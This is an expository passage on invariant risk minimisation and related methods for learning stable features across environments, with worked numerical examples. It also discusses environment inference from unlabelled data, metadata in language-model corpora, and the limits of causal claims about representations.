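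Suppose an employer uses a language model to judge job applications. In the existing records, 30% of applicants are diligent, and 80% of these send a polished letter, compared with 20% of the others. A polished letter then raises the chance that an applicant is diligent from 30% to 63%. Once every applicant uses a language model to write the letter, all the letters are polished and the chance goes back to 30%. No text written before applicants began using the models could have recorded how much this would weaken the signal.

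Context can help here too, since the employer can state in the prompt that applicants now have such tools, and later training data will reflect the change. But the employer has to notice the change first, and the new data arrive only after some bad decisions. Applicants will also adapt to whatever criteria the model uses next. A model that had learned that polished letters indicated diligence because they took effort could have predicted the problem as soon as the effort disappeared. A model might learn this from enough text about effort and signals, as proponents of scaling expect, but it would have to apply the lesson before any data showed that it was needed.

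## Can a training objective find invariances when environments are labelled?

Advocates of scaling keep empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and rely on the training data to include cases where each shortcut fails. Another option is to change the training objective. If every example is labelled with its environment, such as the hospital or country it came from, the objective can penalise a model for using relations that differ between environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known objective of this kind. Its success depends largely on how many environments there are and how they differ.

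### The objective and its practical form

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as follows, where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

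The first line is ERM with equal weight for each environment. The second line excludes features that need different classifiers in different environments. A representation that includes the grass behind a cow fails this condition, because the best classifier gives grass more weight in a country where more of the cows stand on it.

The exact problem is hard because each condition contains a training problem of its own. Any change to Φ can change the best classifier in every environment, so an algorithm would have to find all of them again at each step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at the number 1, so that Φ produces the prediction directly, and replaces the conditions with a penalty:

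minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, no such rescaling helps anywhere. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the three-variable system, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the slope for the rule a·X1 + b·X2 is twice

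e²·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²

With one environment, a curve of rules has a slope of zero. With two environments that have different noise levels, the slope is zero in both only if the bracket and b² are both zero. That leaves b = 0 with either a = 1, the causal rule, or a = 0, which always predicts zero. The causal rule has the lower error, so two environments are enough here.

IRMv1 only approaches this answer. With e² = 10 and e² = 20, the total error is 1.9 for the ERM rule and 30 for the X1 rule, so λ must exceed about 41 before the X1 rule scores better. Even then, the best rule under IRMv1 keeps some weight on X2, about 0.24 when λ is 1,000 and 0.026 when λ is a million. The result can also depend on where training starts, because worse rules lie between the two acceptable ones.

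Part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any group of inputs has the same non-zero linear rule in two environments, even if the exact variances and covariances are known. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion groups to check.

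That result applies to the worst case. Gu and colleagues also give a method that is fast when the variables have a simple enough structure. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error, and the penalty is larger for inputs that make the best rule vary more between environments. Increasing the penalty moves the solution gradually from the ERM rule to the causal one, so a user can stop in between and keep some of the accuracy that would be lost under full invariance.

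*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced risk extrapolation (REx), which instead penalises differences between the average errors in the training environments, for example by adding the variance of these errors to the loss. In the three-variable system, this penalty favours the wrong rule, because the ERM rule's errors (0.92 and 0.96) differ less than the X1 rule's (10 and 20). The paper acknowledges that IRM has an advantage when some environments are noisier than others.

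### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model with two kinds of features:

- The label Y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
- Each environment has the same stable features, which follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c².
- There are also d_e unstable features, with mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Both μ_e and σ_e² can change with the environment.
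- The learner sees a mixture of all these features, from which it is possible in principle to recover them.

The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from having too few environments.

Suppose first that the mixture is linear and the learner uses a linear representation. If the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of unstable features, d_e, then with probability 1 every representation that meets the IRM conditions and has a non-zero classifier uses none of the unstable features. The best such predictor uses all the stable features and works in every possible environment. If E is at most d_e and the unstable means are linearly independent, some representation meets the conditions while using d_e + 1 − E unstable directions. It has strictly lower error than the best stable predictor, so the IRM objective favours it. With 1,000 unstable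 features and ten environments, that representation uses 991 unstable directions.

For example, suppose two unstable features each have variance 1. Their means are (1, 0) times the label in the first environment and (0, 1) times the label in the second. Their sum has a mean equal to the label and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both and is right about 76% of the time. In a third environment, where the means are (−1, 0) times the label, the sum's mean is the negative of the label, and the same classifier is right only 24% of the time.

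Now add one stable feature, with a mean of half the label and a variance of 1. Three predictors meet the IRM conditions in the first two environments:

| Features used | Accuracy in the two training environments | Accuracy in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature alone | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 76% | 24% |
| Both | 81% | 39% |

IRM picks the last, because it has the lowest training error. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments would learn the same linear rule, so the environment labels don't help.

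Adding the third environment to training makes IRM use the stable feature instead. A weighted sum of the unstable features would need the same mean in all three environments, so the weight on the first feature would have to equal both the weight on the second and its own negative, which is possible only if both weights are zero. ERM would still put some weight on the second unstable feature, which predicts the label in one of the three environments.

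However, a third environment helps only if it differs in the right way. If its means were (0.5, 0.5), or even (2, −1), the unstable features would still sum to the label on average. The theorem treats such cases as coincidences and excludes them, but real environments could come close to them, and a limited sample might not show the difference.

Arjovsky and colleagues had given a stricter condition for a related linear problem. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent directions), the condition requires more than d − r + d/r suitably different environments. In the three-variable system this means more than three, although two are enough. They called their theorem pessimistic. In their simulations, three training environments were enough for IRM to estimate the causal weights more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude, even with ten unstable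 features. Those environments differed in their noise levels, and a change in noise can reveal several unstable features at once.

### Predictors that look invariant only in training

Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear representations, which neural networks use. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed why having many environments may not be enough. They define a ball around the centre of each cluster of unstable features seen in training. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input falls inside one of these balls, but uses all the features, as ERM would, when it falls farther from the training data.

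To state the result, take σ_e = 1 and choose any numbers ε > 1 and δ > 0. The constructed predictor matches the best stable predictor on all but a fraction p of the training data, where

p = exp( −d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 )

The predictor's IRMv1 penalty is at most of the order of p² times (c·d_e + the average squared length of the unstable means), where c depends only on ε. With 1,000 unstable features and ε = 1.5, p is about one in 37 trillion, so no realistic amount of training data would be enough to distinguish this predictor from a stable one.

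Now consider a test environment whose cluster centres are at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e away from every training centre. There, the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the inputs, where

q = 2E · exp(−δ²) / (δ√π)

With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.05%, and the required distance is about four times the typical distance between a training example and the centre of its own cluster. If the link between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough, and the ERM rule worked reasonably well in each training environment, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus q.

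This theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training finds it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. The theorem still shows that a near-zero penalty is no evidence of invariance far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to REx and similar objectives. They add that the guarantee would return if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

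### A weaker test than it seems

Kamath and colleagues found another problem, which more environments may not fix. Full IRM requires that no other classifier using the same features, however complicated, would do better in any environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some predictors that rely on a shortcut pass this test.

Their example is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a task in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a shortcut for its label. The label Y, the digit signal X1 and the colour signal X2 are each +1 or −1. X1 disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. X2 disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. With half the squared error as the loss, the best predictors under each objective have these losses:

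| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | IRM with the rescaling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores the colour and predicts 0.8 times the digit signal. The version with the rescaling test relies on colour even more than ERM does. When both signals are +1, it predicts 0.956, while the true averages of Y in the two training environments are 0.946 and 0.929. When the digit signal is +1 and the colour signal is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. In both environments, the first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low, and these errors cancel in the rescaling test.

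Adding more environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the chosen predictor. Increasing λ in IRMv1 makes things worse in this example, because it moves the solution away from ERM and towards greater reliance on colour.

The problem does not always arise. In the original Colored MNIST task, the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour does so 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the training environment. Here the rescaling test finds the same predictor as full IRM. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on real digit images, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original task but did about as well as ERM on the harder one, so the failure was milder than in the theory. They note that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen the IRMv1 settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which is impossible for an environment that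 has not yet appeared.

Limited data make IRM more fragile. With three training environments in which the digit predicts the wrong label exactly 25% of the time, the rescaling test finds the stable predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and changed the colour's by similarly small amounts. No useful predictor met the conditions exactly, so the method returned zero for every input. Samples of several thousand examples typically show deviations of this size. IRMv1 tolerates them if λ is moderate, but abruptly switches to predicting zero when λ is too large. Users therefore need a λ large enough to remove shortcuts but small enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

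Full IRM can fail as well. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove that invariance is not enough in linear classification when the stable features contain all the information about the label. If an animal's shape always determines whether it is a cow, the background adds nothing once the shape is known. Features that include both shape and background then meet the invariance condition, so a classifier may still use the background. Ahuja and colleagues add a limit on how much information the features can carry, which favours leaving the background out, but they also need restrictions on how the environments can differ.

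An invariant set of variables can also include some that are not direct causes of the target. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, under its conditions on the environments, a set is invariant whenever it contains all the direct causes and none of the effects. The direct causes are the smallest such set. The extra variables may be harmless for prediction, but someone who wants to intervene needs to know which ones they are.

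### What the penalties remove

These objectives share an aim but behave differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, use Landau theory to predict what each does as its penalty grows. Physicists developed the theory to describe changes such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. Near the critical temperature the magnetism is weak, so a few simple terms in the energy determine what happens. Similarly, when a model has almost stopped using a shortcut, a few simple terms in the training objective determine whether it stops completely.

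In their basic model, the weight on a feature is a product of two parameters, β = wθ, as in a small two-layer network. A quadratic penalty grows with w², and a quartic one grows with (wθ)². After training, the size of the weight is

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a is the strength of the feature's link to the target in training, and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. The coefficients λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of the quadratic and quartic penalties, and μ is the strength of weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters. The shape of the ordinary loss is described by m.

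In one of their simulations, a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2. Without either penalty, the shortcut has a weight of 0.133. A quadratic penalty of strength 1.05 removes the shortcut. A quartic penalty of the same strength reduces the weight only to 0.091, and one of strength 100 reduces it to 0.003. When the weight is small, the benefit of using the shortcut shrinks in proportion to the weight, while a quartic penalty shrinks with the weight's square, so there is always some small weight at which the benefit exceeds the penalty.

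IRMv1 has no quadratic term, so it belongs to the second group. In the three-variable system, for example, a λ of a million still left some weight on X2. At high strengths, other terms in IRMv1 can make the weight rise and fall or drop suddenly. REx also mostly shrinks shortcuts. Methods that force the average features to be equal across environments have a quadratic term and can remove a shortcut entirely.

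A penalty strong enough to remove a shortcut completely can also remove useful features. A feature disappears once the penalty strength λ₂ reaches (a²/μ − μ)/γ. With μ = 0.2, a shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 1 disappears at 3.0, and a useful feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 disappears at 10.5, so any strength between the two removes only the shortcut. But if sampling noise raises the useful feature's estimated γ to 0.5, it disappears at 2.1, before the shortcut does. Consistent with this, the penalty damaged stable features earlier in simulations with 256 examples per environment than in those with 8,192.

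Some stable information also exists only in combinations of features. Two features may shift in opposite directions between environments while their sum stays the same. When Wang and colleagues simulated such a case, penalising each feature separately destroyed the useful sum. A penalty that took both shifts into account kept the sum and removed the shortcut, which none of the standard methods did consistently. However, they had given this penalty the true sensitivities of the features, which they say a finite number of environments does not determine without further assumptions.

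The formulas are exact only for the basic model, but the same broad patterns appeared in small non-linear networks and on digit images. The theory also takes the features as given, so it does not predict which ones a large network would learn.

### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

Other methods need fewer environments because they use more information from each one. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) use the same linear model as Rosenfeld and colleagues but look for the stable features directly, before training a classifier on them. One version of their method compares how the features spread around their class averages in different environments.

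In the two-environment example, suppose the unstable features have variance 2 in the second environment instead of 1. IRM can still be misled, because the first unstable feature plus twice the second has the same best classifier in both environments. But the difference between the two environments' covariance matrices is zero for the stable feature and non-zero for every combination that includes an unstable one. Two environments are then enough to identify the stable feature, however many unstable features there are, provided that all the unstable features have the same variance within an environment and that this variance differs between the two.

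A version for tasks with k classes needs about d_e/k + 1 environments, because each class provides its own averages to compare. It assumes that these averages vary independently across classes and environments.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow more complicated variances and covariances, provided they have a random component that is independent in each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into groups. In each round, it keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread matches across the environments in a new group. A combination of unstable features that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d_e. In the same setting, ERM and IRM can fail even with d_e environments.

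| Method | Environments needed | Main assumptions beyond linear mixing and bell-shaped features |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_e + 1 | Unstable averages differ in independent directions |
| Comparing averages over k classes | About d_e/k + 1 | Averages vary independently by class and environment |
| Matching spreads in rounds | Grows with log d_e | Spreads have an independent random component |
| Comparing spreads once | 2 | One common variance for all unstable features, which changes between environments |

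All four results assume unlimited data in each environment, and that the stable features have the same distribution for each label in every environment. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that would need only a constant number of environments in their setting, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies heavily on the details of the model. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to the other shortcuts in the table, because a small number of environments gives no guarantee if the assumption about spreads is false.

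### What this means for a web corpus

Developers usually train a language model on one pooled collection of text. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that with a single environment, the conditions of invariant risk minimization (IRM) reduce to empirical risk minimization (ERM). For IRM to differ from ERM, developers would have to keep labels such as the website, date or language of each document.

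Nobody knows how many unstable features web text contains, but the number is probably very large, because opinions, fashions, spelling, typical topics and the habits of each site's writers all vary. The linear theorem suggests that the web could still supply enough environments. If a model's final layer represents each context with 10,000 numbers, there can be at most 10,000 unstable directions among them, so 10,001 suitably different websites could be enough, and the web has far more than that. Next-token prediction also has very many classes, one for each token. With 50,000 tokens and a million unstable features, the formula for k classes gives only 21 environments.

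These figures apply only if the features are fixed and the relations are linear. A language model learns its features during training, and its earlier layers can change to satisfy any penalty on the last one. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result is then relevant, because a large network could recognise the websites in its training data, behave invariantly on them, and behave like an ERM model elsewhere. The averages for each token on each website would also be hard to estimate, since most tokens are rare on most sites. Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because the learner sees only some of the environments, and only finitely many examples from each.

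The type of variation matters more than the number of labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns that a shortcut can look invariant if the environments do not vary the factor behind it. In the job-letter example, a million labelled websites from before applicants used language models would all have supported the link between polish and diligence. They would be like a million environments on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the sum of the unstable features never fails.

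Language also contains variation that a model should keep. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, note that the same words can have different connotations in different communities. In their simplest example, the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise in some environments and x₁ − x₂ plus noise in others. IRM keeps only x₁, which doubles the squared error if all three terms have the same variance. Applying IRM separately within each group of similar environments would also keep x₂.

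This requires knowing which environments belong together. Without that information, the computation needed to find the right grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments, and 20 environments can be split into two groups in more than 500,000 ways. Choraria and colleagues expect information about a text's source, such as its date or community, to make the search unnecessary in many language tasks. Giving the model that information as an input could also keep x₂ useful, and ordinary next-token training can already do that.

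## Can invariances be found in unlabelled text?

IRM can compare environments only if someone has recorded which environment each example came from, and much text has lost that record by the time a model trains on it. Several methods instead sort the examples into environments automatically and then look for relations that stay the same across them, but each method relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the pooled data.

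### Two worlds with identical data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled data alone cannot show which features are stable. Two worlds with different stable features can produce the same pooled data. Suppose the data consist of two equal halves, and each of two features matches the label 80% of the time overall. Within each half, the two features match the label independently of each other. In world A, the first feature matches 80% of the time in both halves, while the second matches 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In world B, the two features swap roles.

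| Features that match the label | World A, half 1 | World A, half 2 | World B, half 1 | World B, half 2 | Pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the first | 8% | 24% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the second | 18% | 14% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples has to treat the two worlds alike, whatever its objective and however many examples it gets. Suppose the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment. If the algorithm relies on the first feature, it will be right 80% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B. If it guesses at random whenever the features disagree, it will be right 45% of the time in either world. If someone had recorded which half of the data each example came from, the algorithm could have checked which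 feature's match rate changed between the halves.

Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the target as its invariant features. They prove that whenever the spurious features are associated with the label in the pooled distribution, there is another causal process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, which include at least part of what was spurious in the first process. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, more data of the same kind does not help to identify the right process.

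### Guessing the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for the environments that would most embarrass an ordinary model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Divide the examples into two environments in the way that makes the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with IRM or another method that uses environment labels.

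The method works best if the reference model relies entirely on the shortcut. The most extreme division then puts the examples where the shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other, and the new model learns to ignore the shortcut.

In the two-worlds example, a reference model that used only the second feature would lead the method to split the data into one environment where that feature is always right and one where it is always wrong. The first feature would match the label 80% of the time in both (64 examples out of 80, and 16 out of 20), so it would look perfectly stable. But the same would happen in world B, where the first feature is the unstable one. The apparent stability comes from how the method divides the data, so it is not evidence about the world.

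Lin and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. In the original Colored MNIST task, a digit's shape is the stable feature and its colour is the shortcut. They built a second data set, MCOLOR, in which colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The two data sets have the same statistics when their environments are pooled. In the test environment, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

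| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Methods like EIIL must also stop training the reference model before it memorises the exceptions to the shortcut, and choosing when to stop usually takes a validation set with human environment labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) removes this need. Cross-risk minimisation (XRM) trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may replace the label with the mistaken answer, and the other network then trains on the new label. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label with probability 0.8. The networks reinforce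 each other's errors until both rely on whatever is easiest to learn. The examples that either network still gets wrong, judged by the original labels, form one environment, and the rest form the other.

On four standard collections of images and text, training on XRM's environments gave an average accuracy of 80.4% on the worst-performing group. Human labels gave about the same, and class labels alone gave 67%. These results depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the stable feature. In the coloured digits, colour is easier to learn than shape. When shape was the stable feature, XRM reached 71% and ERM 37%. When colour was stable, XRM reached 57% and ERM 85%. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and acknowledge that the training data cannot show which method to use. A more recent method, *ProME* (2026), still depends on this assumption, there called the "shortcut-first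 hypothesis".

The hypothesis that easily learned features are shortcuts is often reasonable for photographs, where a network can quickly learn a background colour. But language has many features that are both easy to learn and stable. In film reviews, for example, the word "dreadful" is easy to learn as a sign of a bad review, and it is reliable on most websites. A method based on this hypothesis could train a model to rely less on the word.

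### What extra information must provide

Full environment labels are not the only way out. Lin and colleagues also consider extra information about each example, such as the time or place of its collection. In their method, a small network uses only this information to divide the examples into environments, and it looks for the division that makes the predictor least stable. The predictor in turn learns to withstand that division. Lin and colleagues prove that the method finds the invariant features if the extra information meets two conditions, where H again measures average uncertainty:

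- **It adds nothing to the stable features.** For every possible division, H(label | stable features, division) = H(label | stable features).
- **It exposes every spurious feature.** For each one, some division makes H(label | spurious feature, division) clearly smaller than H(label | spurious feature).

Suppose each example in world A has a date, and the two halves come from different years. Given the first feature, the uncertainty about the label is 0.72 bits whether or not the date is known. Given the second feature, it is 0.72 bits without the date and 0.68 with it. The date therefore meets both conditions. A random serial number would fail the second condition because it is unrelated to the halves. If the task is to tell whether a review is positive, the reviewer's star rating would fail the first condition because it reveals the answer. EIIL's divisions also fail the first condition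 because they can depend on the label.

Lin and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for their method. But their proofs cover only selecting given features or linear combinations of them, so the method has no guarantee for features that a neural network learns.

Their experiments fit the theory. In one, a model trained on houses built up to 1950 had to predict the relative prices of newer ones. With the year of construction as extra information, its squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with hand-made ten-year groups. In another, a model identified land cover from satellite data, with Africa left out of training. Using location as the extra information raised accuracy in Africa from 58% to 66%, but climate data raised it only to 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first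 condition, because climate itself helps to predict land cover.

Users cannot fully check the first condition, because they would already need to know the stable features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes this criticism and proves a similar impossibility result for graph data. It proposes a different assumption, about how consistently the label correlates with stable and with spurious features, but users cannot establish that from pooled data either.

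### What a corpus offers

Text often comes with partial labels. Most web corpora derive from Common Crawl, a public archive that records the address of each web page. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that Common Corpus, a collection of two trillion tokens, has well-documented licensing and authorship metadata. Software can usually detect a document's language. Dates are less dependable. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts, found the date field unreliable for items uploaded from outside the libraries.

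Developers have mostly used such labels to help models adapt. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Scrambled domain names also worked, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, but that quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference.

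Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring the environment when the labels are missing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose grammar depended on hidden choices. For some models, labels revealed those choices in half of the training examples. All the models were then tested on completing sentences without labels. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded just over 80% of the time. Users' prompts are often short, so they may not provide enough context to make up for missing labels.

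Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, used environments to seek invariance instead. They gave a language model a separate output layer for each environment and averaged the layers' predictions. Training alternated between environments, and each step updated only that environment's output layer and the shared body of the model. In one test, the environments were clean Wikipedia articles and the raw code of Wikipedia pages. Trained this way, RoBERTa had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 3.66 on new clean text, compared with 3.93 after ordinary training. Part of this gain came from the separate output layers alone, since a version that had them but did not alternate between environments scored 3.79. Peyrard and colleagues built the environments to differ in a known way, and they stress that the choice of environments determines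 which correlations count as spurious.

Real corpus labels are harder to use for this purpose because source, date, author and language all directly affect the next word. A page in French continues in French, and the name that follows "The president is" depends on the year. For next-token prediction as a whole, these labels fail Lin and colleagues' first condition, and strictly requiring invariance would remove knowledge the model needs. *MAPLE* (2026), which found a modest benefit from keeping the origin of news articles, suggests adding publication dates so that a model can identify which president a question concerns. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods. Requiring invariance across websites makes more sense for narrower questions, such as whether certain symptoms indicate a disease.

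### When the causes are hidden

Lin and colleagues assume that the data contain the relevant features, at worst in scrambled form. In text, variables such as the writer's mood or intended audience are hidden, and a model has to recover them from the words. Researchers in causal representation learning study when this is possible.

Invariances can't be found in unlabelled text without further assumptions. Suppose that sentiment and formality are independent and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are then also independent and follow that distribution. A model that describes texts by "sentiment plus formality" and "sentiment minus formality" therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that uses the original pair. But an intervention that makes a text more cheerful without changing its formality changes one variable in the original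 model and both in the other.

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues, 2024) shows that invariance does not single out the right description. In its setting, a target Y has hidden causes, the observed input is a reversible transformation of those causes, and environments can set the causes to any values. Under these ideal conditions, exactly one rule for predicting Y from the input has the lowest worst-case error, but many representations lead to that rule. For example, if Y = 2·Z1 + 3·Z2 plus noise, one could replace the causes Z1 and Z2 with U = 2·Z1 + 3·Z2 and V = Z1, and predict Y from U alone. The predictions would be the same in every environment, so testing their stability could not distinguish Z1 and Z2 from U and V. Requiring Y to depend linearly on the hidden variables does not solve the problem, because it constrains the representation in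 only one direction.

Robust prediction is therefore possible without recovering the causes. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes that the best policy depends on the environment. In Bing and colleagues' setting, Y affects none of the hidden variables and no intervention acts on Y, so one rule is best in every environment.

Other assumptions can make hidden causes identifiable. Bing and colleagues list data from suitable interventions, knowledge of which variables each intervention changed, and restrictions on how the causes produce the input. They say it is unclear what invariance would add to these results. Even an identifiable structure may be impractical to find. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where an exhaustive search would find the one stable direction from a moderate amount of data,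 but no fast algorithm can, assuming a related problem is computationally hard.

### What next-token prediction recovers

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask how much of the hidden structure a language model learns from next-token training alone. In their theory, hidden concepts with a limited number of values, such as topic or sentiment, produce both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may influence one another in any way. Once they are known, the context carries no further information about the next token. Liu and colleagues prove that the model's internal representation of the context, f(x), is then approximately

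f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The representation is thus a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would give to each combination. The result needs several assumptions:

- Training reaches the true probabilities of the next token, which requires enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation.
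- The model's output vectors for different tokens are varied enough to span the whole representation.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts differ only slightly between the tokens used in the proof, both with and without the context.

The last assumption is delicate because the matrix A depends on how the probabilities of the concepts differ between tokens. These differences must be large enough to carry information but small enough for the approximation to hold.

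The theorem is still remarkable because the training needs no concept labels. It also fits related work. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) compares all next-token predictors that give the same probabilities. It studies linear properties, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" inside a model. It proves that, under suitable conditions, such properties hold in all of these predictors or in none. The regularities may therefore reflect the distribution of text more than the details of one network.

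But a linear mixture is not yet a causal model, for two reasons. First, the concepts remain mixed together. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a typical representation has a few thousand numbers, so different probability distributions over these combinations can produce the same representation. Liu and colleagues leave separating the concepts to future work. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has a similar limit. It identifies a summary of the context that is sufficient for prediction, but only up to a reversible transformation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) tries to identify individual concepts by adding assumptions about causal minimality.

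Separating the concepts would still not reveal which of them cause which. In the earlier betting example, the same records fitted both a world in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Suppose X and Y were the hidden concepts behind a collection of texts, and they produced text in the same way in both worlds. Every text would then have the same probability in both worlds, as would every combination of X and Y given a text. The ideal representation would also be the same, so it could not show whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

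Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on several families of language models, using pairs of texts for 27 two-valued concepts. For each concept, they compared the difference between the paired representations with the weights of a classifier trained to distinguish the two values. The differences aligned with the weights for the same concept and mostly did not align with those for other concepts, as the theory predicts. This is fairly weak evidence, because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs, and a good classifier's weights would tend to align with the difference anyway.

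### Claims to have found causal structure inside models

A claim that a model contains causal structure can mean that some part of the network affects its behaviour, or that the network represents what causes what in the world. Researchers can test the first kind of claim by experiment, because they can change any activation and watch the result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that even these claims often go beyond the evidence. They sort common findings by Pearl's three layers of association, intervention and counterfactuals:

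| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier can read a concept from the activations | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Replacing some activations changes the behaviour | These activations can affect behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether they are necessary, or the only route |
| A few active features at a time can reconstruct the activations | A compact description exists | Whether a different one would do as well |
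| Adding a certain direction makes the model refuse more often | The direction can control refusal | Whether it is the variable the model itself uses |

The third row describes sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features. They have the same problem as sentiment and formality, because several sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. The Othello experiment that Richens and Everitt cite belongs in the second row. It showed that the network's internal representation of the board affected its predicted moves, but could not show that nothing else did.

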